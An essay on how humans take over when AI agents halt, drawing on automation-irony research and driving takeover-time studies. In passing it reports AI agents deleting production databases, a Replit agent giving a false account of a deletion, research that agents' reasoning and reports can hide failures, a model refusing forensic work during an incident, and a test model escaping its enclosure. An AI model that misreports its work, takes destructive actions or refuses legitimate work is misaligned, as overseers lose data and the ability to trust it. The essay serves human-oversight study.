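# Whether Humans Can Take Over from AI Agents at the Moment of Crisis

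## What it means to take over from a halted system

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a command line or a database, to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction between them. Organisations that give agents important work usually assume that a person will finish the job if the agent stops. A halt is when an automated system stops before finishing its task, whether on command, through failure or because it has reached its limits. A takeover is the process by which a person resumes the task, and it ends only when the situation is stable again. The person expected to take over is the fallback operator. Psychologists and engineers studied takeovers in chemical plants, cockpits and cars long before AI agents existed, and much of what they learned applies to agents too.

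Alexey Grigorev, who runs a community offering free data engineering courses, took over from an AI agent in February 2026. As he tells it in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website alongside his existing one. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev expected five or six new items, but the plan listed a hundred. Because he had switched off the permission checks, the agent was already creating them when he noticed. He stopped it and worked out that the state file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform on the new one had started from an empty list and begun building everything again.

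Up to this point he had done well. He then told the agent to delete the duplicates and leave the live system alone, and meanwhile fetched the real state file from the old laptop. Grigorev did not notice that the agent had unpacked that file into the working folder, so that the list of items now described his live system. When the agent suggested destroying everything on the list with one command instead of removing items one by one, he agreed. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups, which put two and a half years of data at risk, according to the AI Incident Database. Amazon's cloud service had a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to make available to him.

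Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains only the hundred duplicates. The deletion came after Grigorev had stopped the agent, and resulted from what he believed about the half-finished work. The job was not urgent until the site went down, and he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. When can an organisation count on people to do better with less time, less expertise and more systems to look after?

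### Why the system stopped

What a fallback operator has to work with depends heavily on why the system halted. In the best case, the system detects that it has reached its limits and issues a takeover request, a signal that a person must resume control. SAE International (2016), the engineering body whose standard classifies driving automation, gives the example of a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, meets a crash scene it cannot handle and asks the person in the driver's seat to steer around it. The software entrepreneur Boris Tane wants a similar arrangement for computer operations, in which agents answer the alarms, gather the evidence and then page a person only for problems they cannot solve.

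In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) worries that people will be paged too late. He expects agents to handle many faults well but eventually meet one they can't fix, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. People would arrive after several failed repairs and might have to work against agents that were still making changes. This is a forecast, but it identifies a real weakness in relying on agents to request help. An agent has to recognise when a fault is beyond its ability, and the faults where it fails to do so are likely to be among the hardest.

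Some limits come from the system's maker. *The safety penalty* (David Bianco, 2026) describes the response to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after an OpenAI test model escaped its enclosure in July 2026. Hugging Face's usual commercial language model for investigations refused to do the forensic work. Staff switched to an open-weight model they could run themselves, which delayed the response. Bianco is making a case for giving defenders less restricted models, but his practical point is hard to dispute. Few organisations could have switched so fast, and in the rest, analysts must go back to working by hand in the middle of an attack whenever the model refuses.

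A system can also fail or become unavailable. On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all had trouble within the same few hours. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that Anthropic's models slowed sharply at 15:23 local time and the company installed a fix at 18:16, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex were unstable from 16:43 to 18:55. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reports problems in fifteen OpenAI services that day. An afternoon's interruption is a nuisance for most users, and the Monitor article expresses some surprise that the world had kept going. Two months later, customers could not start new runs of OpenAI's Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, longer than an ordinary shift (APIStatus.watch, *OpenAI outage*, 2026).

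Such days seem to be getting more common. The network-measurement firm Ookla counted days on which user complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the United States, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Failures may have risen less than the count suggests, because the median covers the whole period and growth in the number of users could by itself push some later days above the threshold.

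Finally, people stop systems that are misbehaving, as Grigorev did. They will naturally ask the agent what it has done, but this is when its answer deserves the least trust. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit wiped a customer's database. The customer told Fortune (2025) that if he had known then what he learned later, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion and found it to be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. Agents also sometimes misrepresent what their tools returned. An operator who has stopped an agent for misbehaving therefore has to check its summary against logs, files and the affected systems, which takes time that a plain outage might not have required.

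### The stages of a takeover

Whatever the cause, the operator has to notice the halt, stop what they are doing, orient themselves, diagnose the problem, decide on a response, act, and stabilise the situation.

Noticing is quick if an alarm sounds and slow if the only sign is something missing, such as a report that never arrives. Leaving other work also takes time. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found that people juggling several tasks resume control more slowly, and that people who feel no time pressure may also take longer. Orientation means regaining situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The operator needs this awareness before looking for the cause and choosing whether to repair the fault, reverse the unfinished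 work or move the system to a safe state. A system in a safe state can stay there for a while without causing harm, like a car parked off the road. After acting, the operator still has to watch long enough to know that the action worked and caused no new problems.

Real takeovers are less orderly. A driver may brake before understanding what is happening, and an engineer whose first repair fails goes back to diagnosis. Research on driving usually reports takeover time, the seconds from the request, or from the critical event, to the person's first deliberate control action. A driver can take that action without knowing why the car handed back control, so a short takeover time doesn't show that the driver understood the situation.

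### What has to be true for a takeover to work

Three conditions have to hold together. The stages must fit within the time budget, which runs from the request to the point at which harm occurs or the automation stops working. The operator's remaining skill must meet the demands of the situation. Enough operators must be free for the number of systems that need them. In symbols, with *t* for the length of each stage:

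*t*(notice) + *t*(leave) + *t*(orient) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(stabilise) ≤ time budget

remaining skill ≥ skill demanded

free operators ≥ operators needed

An invented example shows how they interact. Two agents are moving customer accounts from one database to another when both halt, each leaving a batch of accounts locked. Payments from those accounts will start to fail in 30 minutes. A practised engineer needs 25 minutes: 2 to notice, 1 to drop other work, 9 to get oriented, 6 to diagnose, 2 to decide, 3 to act and 2 to confirm the result. The repair is a 6 on a ten-point scale of difficulty, and the engineers on duty can manage a 7 without the AI they normally use. Each batch needs one engineer, and two are free.

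| What changes | Minutes needed (30 available) | Skill (6 demanded) | Free engineers (2 needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 7 | 2 | Both batches recovered |
| Engineers had not followed the work, so orientation takes 18 minutes | 34 | 7 | 2 | Both recovered 4 minutes too late |
| Engineers are out of practice | 25 | 5 | 2 | Nobody can make the repair |
| One engineer is busy elsewhere | 25 | 7 | 1 | One batch recovered in time, the other after 50 minutes |

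Each failure has a single cause, and a surplus of something else does not fix it. Ten more engineers with a skill of 5 still could not make the repair. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would hold only about 73 times in 100. In practice, the conditions affect one another. An engineer who is out of practice also diagnoses slowly, and one who is covering several jobs takes longer to get oriented in each, so a shortage of skill or staff often appears first as a shortage of time.

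Someone can meet all three conditions and still fail. Grigorev had time, skill and only one system to look after. He acted on an understanding of the situation that had been right a few minutes earlier, and nothing prompted him to check it again.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic explanation of why good automation tends to undermine these conditions. The paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

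In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the two jobs the designer could not work out how to automate, which are watching the automatic system and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong. Operators no longer do the routine work, so they lose the practice that kept them good at these remaining jobs.

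An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have it. Researchers now use the term "skill decay"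 for the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice, and they have measured it in several professions.

Besides skill, the operator would need to know what this plant is doing that day. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has no such period and can only decide on minimal information. By that standard, nine minutes for orientation in the example above is an optimistic estimate.

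Bainbridge thought that operators could not stay ready by watching closely. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. And if a computer was given the job because it can decide faster and consider more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the result, which is that people who have been watching a process respond to its failures more slowly and less well than people who have been running it.

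She concludes that automation paradoxically leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control of the process could do. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Much of this rests on observation and on other people's experiments, and Bainbridge did not claim that takeovers always fail. She noted that frequent alarms keep operators experienced and that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. How far her argument applies to office work is less certain. Vu and colleagues point out that research on automation has concentrated on physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and they ask how much of it applies to ordinary business processes, although they find the loss of process knowledge plausible there. Mitchell and colleagues are more confident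 that the irony applies to AI agents. Their position paper draws together other people's results, but they add that someone who learns a job with an agent from the first day may never acquire the skill needed to take over from it, a problem that Bainbridge's operators mostly did not have.

Bainbridge also argued that the right response depends on how fast the failure unfolds. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is acceptable. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

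### Who is the fallback in an automated car

Car engineers have turned this choice into a formal classification. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on the roles of the person and the system in driving and in the fallback. SAE slides on the website of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describe the relevant test as whether the driver will act as the fallback when the vehicle or the automated feature is not operating normally.

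At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and does everything else. The driver must be ready to take over at any moment, possibly without warning.

Level 3, conditional automation, lets the driver look away, because the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. The driver must still resume control on request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a snowstorm as one reason for such a request. According to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver must also respond to relevant failures in the vehicle and decide whether and how to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", SAE's term for a safe state. They must do so "in a timely manner", which does not specify how many seconds a person needs.

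At Level 4, high automation, the system acts as its own fallback within the area or conditions it is built for. In SAE's 2016 example, a driverless vehicle that suffers a failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The boundary with Level 3 is not perfectly sharp, because the 2021 revision allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Unlike a Level 4 design, though, a Level 3 design depends on someone being ready to drive.

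The levels describe the role each party has by design, regardless of what it actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. If the levels are applied to software, Tane's on-call agents would be Level 3, since the engineer is free to sleep until paged. Grigorev had a Level 2 role, but he was, in his own words, "half-watching" when his database disappeared.

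## How long drivers need to take back control

A Level 3 driver must respond "in a timely manner", and researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to measure how long drivers take. On average, volunteers, mostly in simulators, make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals after two to three seconds. A car designed to allow only the average time would give many drivers too little.

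### A standard experiment

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment whose methods many later researchers adopted. Thirty-two BMW employees took turns in a full-size car body on a moving platform, with a 180-degree view of a simulated three-lane motorway. Each first took a practice drive to learn the controls and get used to the takeover request. In the test, the car drove at up to 120 km/h, and the researchers told participants that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked for help. The researchers kept participants' eyes off the road with a visual search task in 30-second bursts, which half did on a handheld tablet and half on a display in the centre console.

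The request came after about 14 minutes, in the middle of one of these bursts. The car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed crashed vehicles blocking the way, while a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the dashboard. At 120 km/h, half the participants were 5 seconds (167 metres) from the wreck and half were 7 seconds (233 metres) from it. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, though anyone who had been looking at a screen had to check to know this.

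Takeover time was measured from the tone to the driver's first deliberate action. The researchers ignored steering of less than 2 degrees and braking of less than 10% of the pedal's range, because people also nudge the controls by accident or to steady the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists average takeover times of 2.10 seconds for drivers given 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds for drivers given 7. Four people who drove the 5-second version by hand, without a warning tone, needed 1.23 seconds.

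Takeover time does not include the time a driver spends changing lanes and steadying the car. Some researchers stop timing even earlier, when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, so takeover times from different laboratories are not always comparable.

### What speeds drivers up and slows them down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of the studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time.

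Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment near the low end, people only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. Near the high end, drivers had a 60-second countdown and evidently felt no need to hurry.

To find out what caused such differences, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as whether the driver was holding a phone. These pairs are the best evidence of cause and effect, but some of the comparisons rest on only four or five studies. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Its baseline was a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task with empty hands and hears a request to take over. This driver has at most 8 seconds before a collision and does not have to consider other traffic. The model's estimate for this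 baseline was 2.15 seconds.

| What changes | Difference in paired conditions (seconds) | Difference in the model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or a less urgent situation | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Driver is holding a device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Driver is doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Other traffic matters | +0.49* | +0.43 |
| Request includes a sound | −1.41* | −0.51 |
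| Request includes a vibration | −1.41* | −0.35 |
| Driver has already done one takeover in the experiment | −1.00 | not estimated |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54* | not estimated |

*Five or fewer studies. The paired figures for sound and vibration are comparisons with a purely visual request.*

The two methods give the same direction for every effect they share, but their estimates of the size differ by a factor of two or more for handheld devices and alerts. Designers should treat these figures as rough.

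Drivers take longer to take over when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen, because they have to put the phone somewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, drew on 42 papers and similarly found that tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld devices in any car that might make an urgent takeover request, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead.

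Age made no consistent difference, although the experiments compared groups as far apart as 20 and 70. Older people process information more slowly, but they may compensate by driving cautiously and not getting absorbed in the other task. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, though, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take back control, and younger ones took 3.61.

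Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 51 studies and found that takeover time fell by about 11% with each step up in traffic volume, possibly because busy roads keep drivers alert. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed drivers down, since they have to look around before moving. The second result is more convincing. Comparisons between experiments can pick up other differences between laboratories that study busy roads and those that study empty ones, but traffic also slows drivers when researchers vary it within one experiment. In a study by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic.

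The two teams also disagree about urgency. Sekadakis and Yannis found that it lengthened takeover time by 37%, while Zhang and colleagues found that it shortened takeover time. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues counted a short time budget as urgency, whereas Sekadakis and Yannis treated the time budget as a separate variable.

### How much a better alert can do

Drivers who are looking at a screen can miss a dashboard light, so a takeover request needs a sound or a vibration. Sekadakis and Yannis estimate that a takeover request cuts takeover time by 65% compared with no request, and that a head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, cuts it by 15%. The 65% figure looks too large, because a request saved 0.58 seconds in the paired conditions of Zhang and colleagues, closer to a fifth of a typical takeover time.

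Raw averages can also be misleading about the effect of alerts. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers who got no request to take over responded faster on average (2.40 seconds) than drivers who got one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because experiments without a request tend to concern Level 2 automation, where drivers are already supposed to be watching the road.

Once a takeover request includes sound, further refinements save little time. Yoon and colleagues compared seven combinations of light, sound and vibration, and Liang and colleagues reproduce the results. Drivers who were on the phone took an average of 2.56 seconds to take over after a purely visual request, 2.32 after sound alone, and 2.11 after light and sound together. Adding vibration to both did not help (2.22). In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, requests that indicate where the hazard is had almost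 no effect on takeover time, though they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it would be more useful to prepare and train drivers than to invent new alerts. Their figures support this, since drivers who had taken over once before were about a second faster.

### Why drivers with more time act later

Drivers given a longer time budget wait longer before acting, which need not be a sign of complacency. Zhang and colleagues draw on the psychologist Heikki Summala's earlier work on braking, which distinguished how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to. Drivers with time to spare first check the mirrors and get into a comfortable driving position, while those without it act on what they saw at first glance.

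The experiment at BMW shows where the time goes. Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre once the driver begins to act. Drivers given 5 seconds began to act after 2.10 seconds, leaving a buffer of 2.90 seconds. Drivers given 7 seconds began after 2.89 seconds, leaving 4.11 seconds. They used 0.79 of their two extra seconds to assess the situation and kept 1.21 for the manoeuvre.

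More of the drivers given 7 seconds steered around the wreck instead of braking. Gold and colleagues interpret braking as a sign that the driver has too little time, because slowing the car gives the driver longer to decide. In the 5-second group, time pressure led three people to stop completely when they didn't need to or swerve onto the hard shoulder. Peak accelerations were also lower with 7 seconds, but with usable data from 28 participants, that difference could easily have been due to chance. Few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

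A short takeover time may be a sign of danger. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter times went together with harsher braking and steering, more weaving and somewhat more crashes. Acting quickly may not have caused the crashes, because an obstacle close ahead both makes drivers hurry and makes a collision more likely. But anyone who tries to make a car safer by reducing the average takeover time could easily make it less safe, and Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low average as a goal.

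It also follows that the experiments measure how long drivers take when given a particular amount of time, not how long they need in any absolute sense. An early review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. The increase eventually levels off. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, the averages were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08, so nearly all the time beyond 7 seconds went into the buffer.

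### How large the buffer should be

Seven seconds became the usual time budget in experiments after the work at BMW, although Gold and colleagues still saw the effects of automation at that setting. Recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommended budgets exceed the takeover times by an average of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On this evidence, most of the time a driver needs comes after the usual measurement stops.

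Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to measure how much time drivers need to have left after their first action. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task, and had 7 seconds each time. Nobody crashed. Drivers with 5 or 6 seconds left were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and manoeuvred most smoothly. Having 6 seconds left was only slightly better than having 5.

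This result is weaker than it looks because the time budget never changed. The buffer depended only on how quickly the driver acted, so a driver with 6 seconds left had responded within about one second. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more time from the benefits of quick reactions or an easy situation. It also could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

The same drivers also said how much time they would have liked, and most wanted more than 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues summarise the answers in a formula:

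preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to act would want about 8.5 seconds in all, and one who takes 6 seconds would want about 11.3. Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time from the situation and the driver's state, then add a buffer of 5.3 or 6.35 seconds. This rule matched the time drivers wanted 13% more closely than a fixed 7 seconds did, but the researchers derived the rule from those same preferences, and no driver in the experiment tried a system that adjusted the time allowed.

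Drivers may also be given too much time. Liang and colleagues' review describes an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows and then get worse, because drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm or drift back to what they were doing. The evidence for the improvement is good, but the evidence for the later decline is weaker. Some researchers found a plateau rather than a decline, Wu and colleagues recommended the longest budget they had tested, and in one study elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. For a motorway exit that the car can predict minutes ahead, an early request followed by a reminder may do no harm. When an obstacle appears suddenly, designers can't choose the budget, because it is limited to the sensors' range divided by the car's speed.

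### Why the average misleads

The slowest drivers are the most likely to crash, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long they take. Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, but some drivers take far longer than the mean. Published averages also exclude participants who never reacted, because they had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the averages too low.

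A calculation gives a feel for the slow end. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a measurement. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. The logarithms then have these parameters:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 2.7)²) ≈ 0.269, so σ ≈ 0.519

μ = ln(2.7) − σ² / 2 ≈ 0.859

Half of all drivers act within 2.4 seconds. About 1 driver in 370 takes longer than 10 seconds, which is (ln 10 − 0.859) / 0.519 ≈ 2.78 standard deviations above the mean on a logarithmic scale. To give 99.9% of drivers time for a first action, the car would have to allow nearly 12 seconds. If 10,000 cars each made one takeover request a week, about 27 drivers a week would not have acted after 10 seconds.

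The illustration assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, or 56% of the mean, which is higher than is typical. In the 28 conditions tabulated in Liang and colleagues' review, the standard deviation between drivers ranges from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. As a percentage of each condition's mean, it ranges from 26% to 61%, with a median of 43%. A more typical standard deviation for a mean of 2.7 seconds would therefore be about 1.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but it measures how much the 520 averages differ from one another, not how much individual drivers differ.

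| Assumed standard deviation (mean 2.7 seconds) | Slower than 7 seconds | Slower than 10 seconds | Time needed to cover 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,000 | 9.2 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 1 in 55 | 1 in 370 | 11.7 seconds |
| 1.8 seconds | 1 in 33 | 1 in 145 | 14.6 seconds |

Even if the average takeover time stays the same, a modest change in the spread of times changes the number of drivers who miss a 10-second limit more than tenfold. Many experiments have only about 20 participants, which is too few to show which spread is right, because an event that happens once in a thousand takeovers will almost never turn up.

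The 1-in-370 figure is therefore somewhat pessimistic for alert volunteers, but it may be too optimistic for heavily distracted ones. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a study by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath for the German insurers, examined how long drivers need to regain full physical and mental control. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove in a stationary simulator. According to UDV, the insurers' accident research institute, after a very distracting drive it took 3 to 4 seconds for 90% of them to look at the road, 6 to 7 seconds to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds to switch the automation off.

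In the illustration, 90% of drivers have acted within 4.6 seconds. The comparison is inexact because switching off the system comes after first touching the brake, but the gap is wide. If the illustrative curve were stretched so that its 90% point fell at 7.5 seconds, its 99.9% point would fall at about 19 seconds.

These times exclude the buffer. If the driver needs 11.7 seconds to take the first action and 5 more for the manoeuvre, a car travelling at 120 km/h would have to detect the problem more than 550 metres ahead.

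### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Volunteers in these studies know that something is going to happen. Martens and Zhang (2020) list this among the limits of the meta-analysis in their presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and the effect is probably considerable. Drivers who could see a request coming were about half a second faster, and people were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. Liang and colleagues' drivers met nine requests, each within a minute of switching the automation on. An owner whose car makes its first request after months of trouble-free motorway driving has had no such practice and has little reason to expect it.

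DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, which describes a test by the German vehicle inspection company, suggests that taking over depends heavily on understanding the car's instructions. Some participants took over too late or not at all. Drivers did better when the instruction was clear, but still needed 5.1 seconds on average to get their hands on the wheel, and four made no attempt to take control.

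Experiments are also short compared with a motorway journey. The 14 minutes of automated driving in the BMW experiment is long for this research. Zhang and colleagues wanted to include the length of the drive and the driver's drowsiness in their analysis but couldn't, because too many papers had not recorded them. UDV's *Tiredness and level 3* also notes how few studies had looked at either. The limited evidence suggests, as expected, that tiredness makes taking over harder. In the few studies that tested it, closing the eyes before the request added 1.19 seconds to the takeover time. Liang and colleagues cite work by Feldhütter and colleagues in which tired drivers with a 5-second time budget braked harder, made more inappropriate first moves and ran a greater risk of crashing than alert ones. No reasonable addition to the time budget would cover a driver who is fast asleep.

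Simulators could instead overstate the time drivers need, because nobody gets hurt in one and participants may feel less need to hurry. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Favarò and colleagues examined the largest set of road data, 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the laboratory figure.

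That is encouraging only for cars whose drivers are paying attention. Companies that test automated cars on public roads employ people to watch the road and step in, a job closer to Level 2 than to Level 3. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, moving from Level 3 to Level 2 with all else equal cuts the estimate from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds, and a professional who has nothing else to do could well be even faster. We therefore can't infer from the road records how a private owner would respond after half an hour of answering emails.

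Participants in all of these experiments also have the advantage that they still drive. Braking and steering are habits for them, they can see most of what they need to know through the windscreen, and their usual task is to avoid one obstacle. Even so, the time needed for nearly all of them to take over is several times the average. The engineer in the earlier example, who needed 25 minutes to rescue a batch of locked accounts, could not see the problem at a glance and had to reconstruct it from records before making a repair. Driving experiments also cannot show how takeover time changes when people have stopped doing the job by hand, because almost nobody has yet spent years being driven by a car and then had to take the wheel.

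## Why operators do not understand the situation they inherit

After an operator first moves the controls, how the takeover goes depends largely on how well they understand the situation. Experiments and accident reports show why operators often understand it poorly after watching a machine work for a while.

### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

The standard definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next). A driver who takes over on a motorway might perceive a van in the next lane, comprehend that the lane isn't free because the van is going faster, and project that it will have passed in four seconds.

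These levels take different amounts of time to rebuild. In an experiment from Zhenji Lu's doctoral thesis (2019), 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long, and then placed the other cars on a plan of the road. Their placements stopped improving once the clips were 7 to 12 seconds long, but their judgements of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. They only had to watch, so a driver who is also steering would probably need longer.

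Passive monitoring weakens all three levels. Perception suffers because attention lapses and because automatic corrections hide the early signs of trouble, as Bainbridge argued.

Automation makes a situation harder to understand because the operator has to understand the automation as well as the process. One of Endsley's examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they knew what number they had entered but misunderstood how the autopilot would use it.

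Operators who only watch a process are worse at projection because watching teaches them less than controlling does. They may see the temperature fall without knowing which valve the computer opened, so they learn little about what opening that valve would do next time.

Even an obvious failure does not always make people take over. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes experiments in which people could leave a simple sorting task to an automatic system or do it themselves. When the system failed, a third of the pilots who took part kept using it throughout the failure. They may not have noticed the failure, or may have expected the system to recover.

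### The experiment behind the out-of-the-loop problem

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Endsley and Esin Kiris, reports the best-known test of passive monitoring. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The researchers varied how much of the decision the program took over.

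| Level of automation | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing the program's recommendation |
| Consensual | The program, if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The program, unless the person vetoes its choice |
| Full | The program alone |

The program then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had been working with it took longer to decide than people who had worked manually all along. The delay was greatest after full automation and smaller at the intermediate levels.

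Endsley and Kiris also questioned participants about the situation. Those who had used full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but they understood less of what the facts meant for their goal. Telling operators to pay attention may therefore not solve the problem, because these participants had paid enough attention to perceive the facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. At the intermediate levels of automation, people still had to weigh the options, so they had already done part of the thinking when the program failed.

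The experiment measured how long people took to decide in a simple task. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, later had 30 people do a more demanding control task in which the automation failed several times. Recovery was worst when the computer had been carrying out the actions. When the computer had been choosing among the options, people reported a lower workload and had better situation awareness, perhaps because they had more attention to spare for watching. The effect of automation therefore depends on which part of the job the machine does, as well as how much of it.

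### Steering before understanding

Driving experiments show how long the later stages of a takeover last. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 mph. On one drive, it handed back control every six minutes, for a minute at a time. On the other, it handed back control whenever a camera detected that the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

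For the first 10 seconds after a handover, drivers made few steering corrections and the car held its line. This steadiness is misleading, because the automation had left the car in the middle of its lane. Corrections then rose sharply, and the car wandered more within its lane. Steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre.

Drivers kept their eyes on the road ahead more steadily when the automation handed over control at a fixed interval. When it switched off because they had looked away, drivers took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus and kept looking around erratically for up to 40. Merat and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability. But the second system handed over control when drivers were not paying attention, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unexpected handover from the effect of inattention.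 The car also did not wander significantly more in one drive than in the other. And because the researchers did not compare driving after a handover with ordinary manual driving, some of the unsteadiness may be how people normally drive that simulator.

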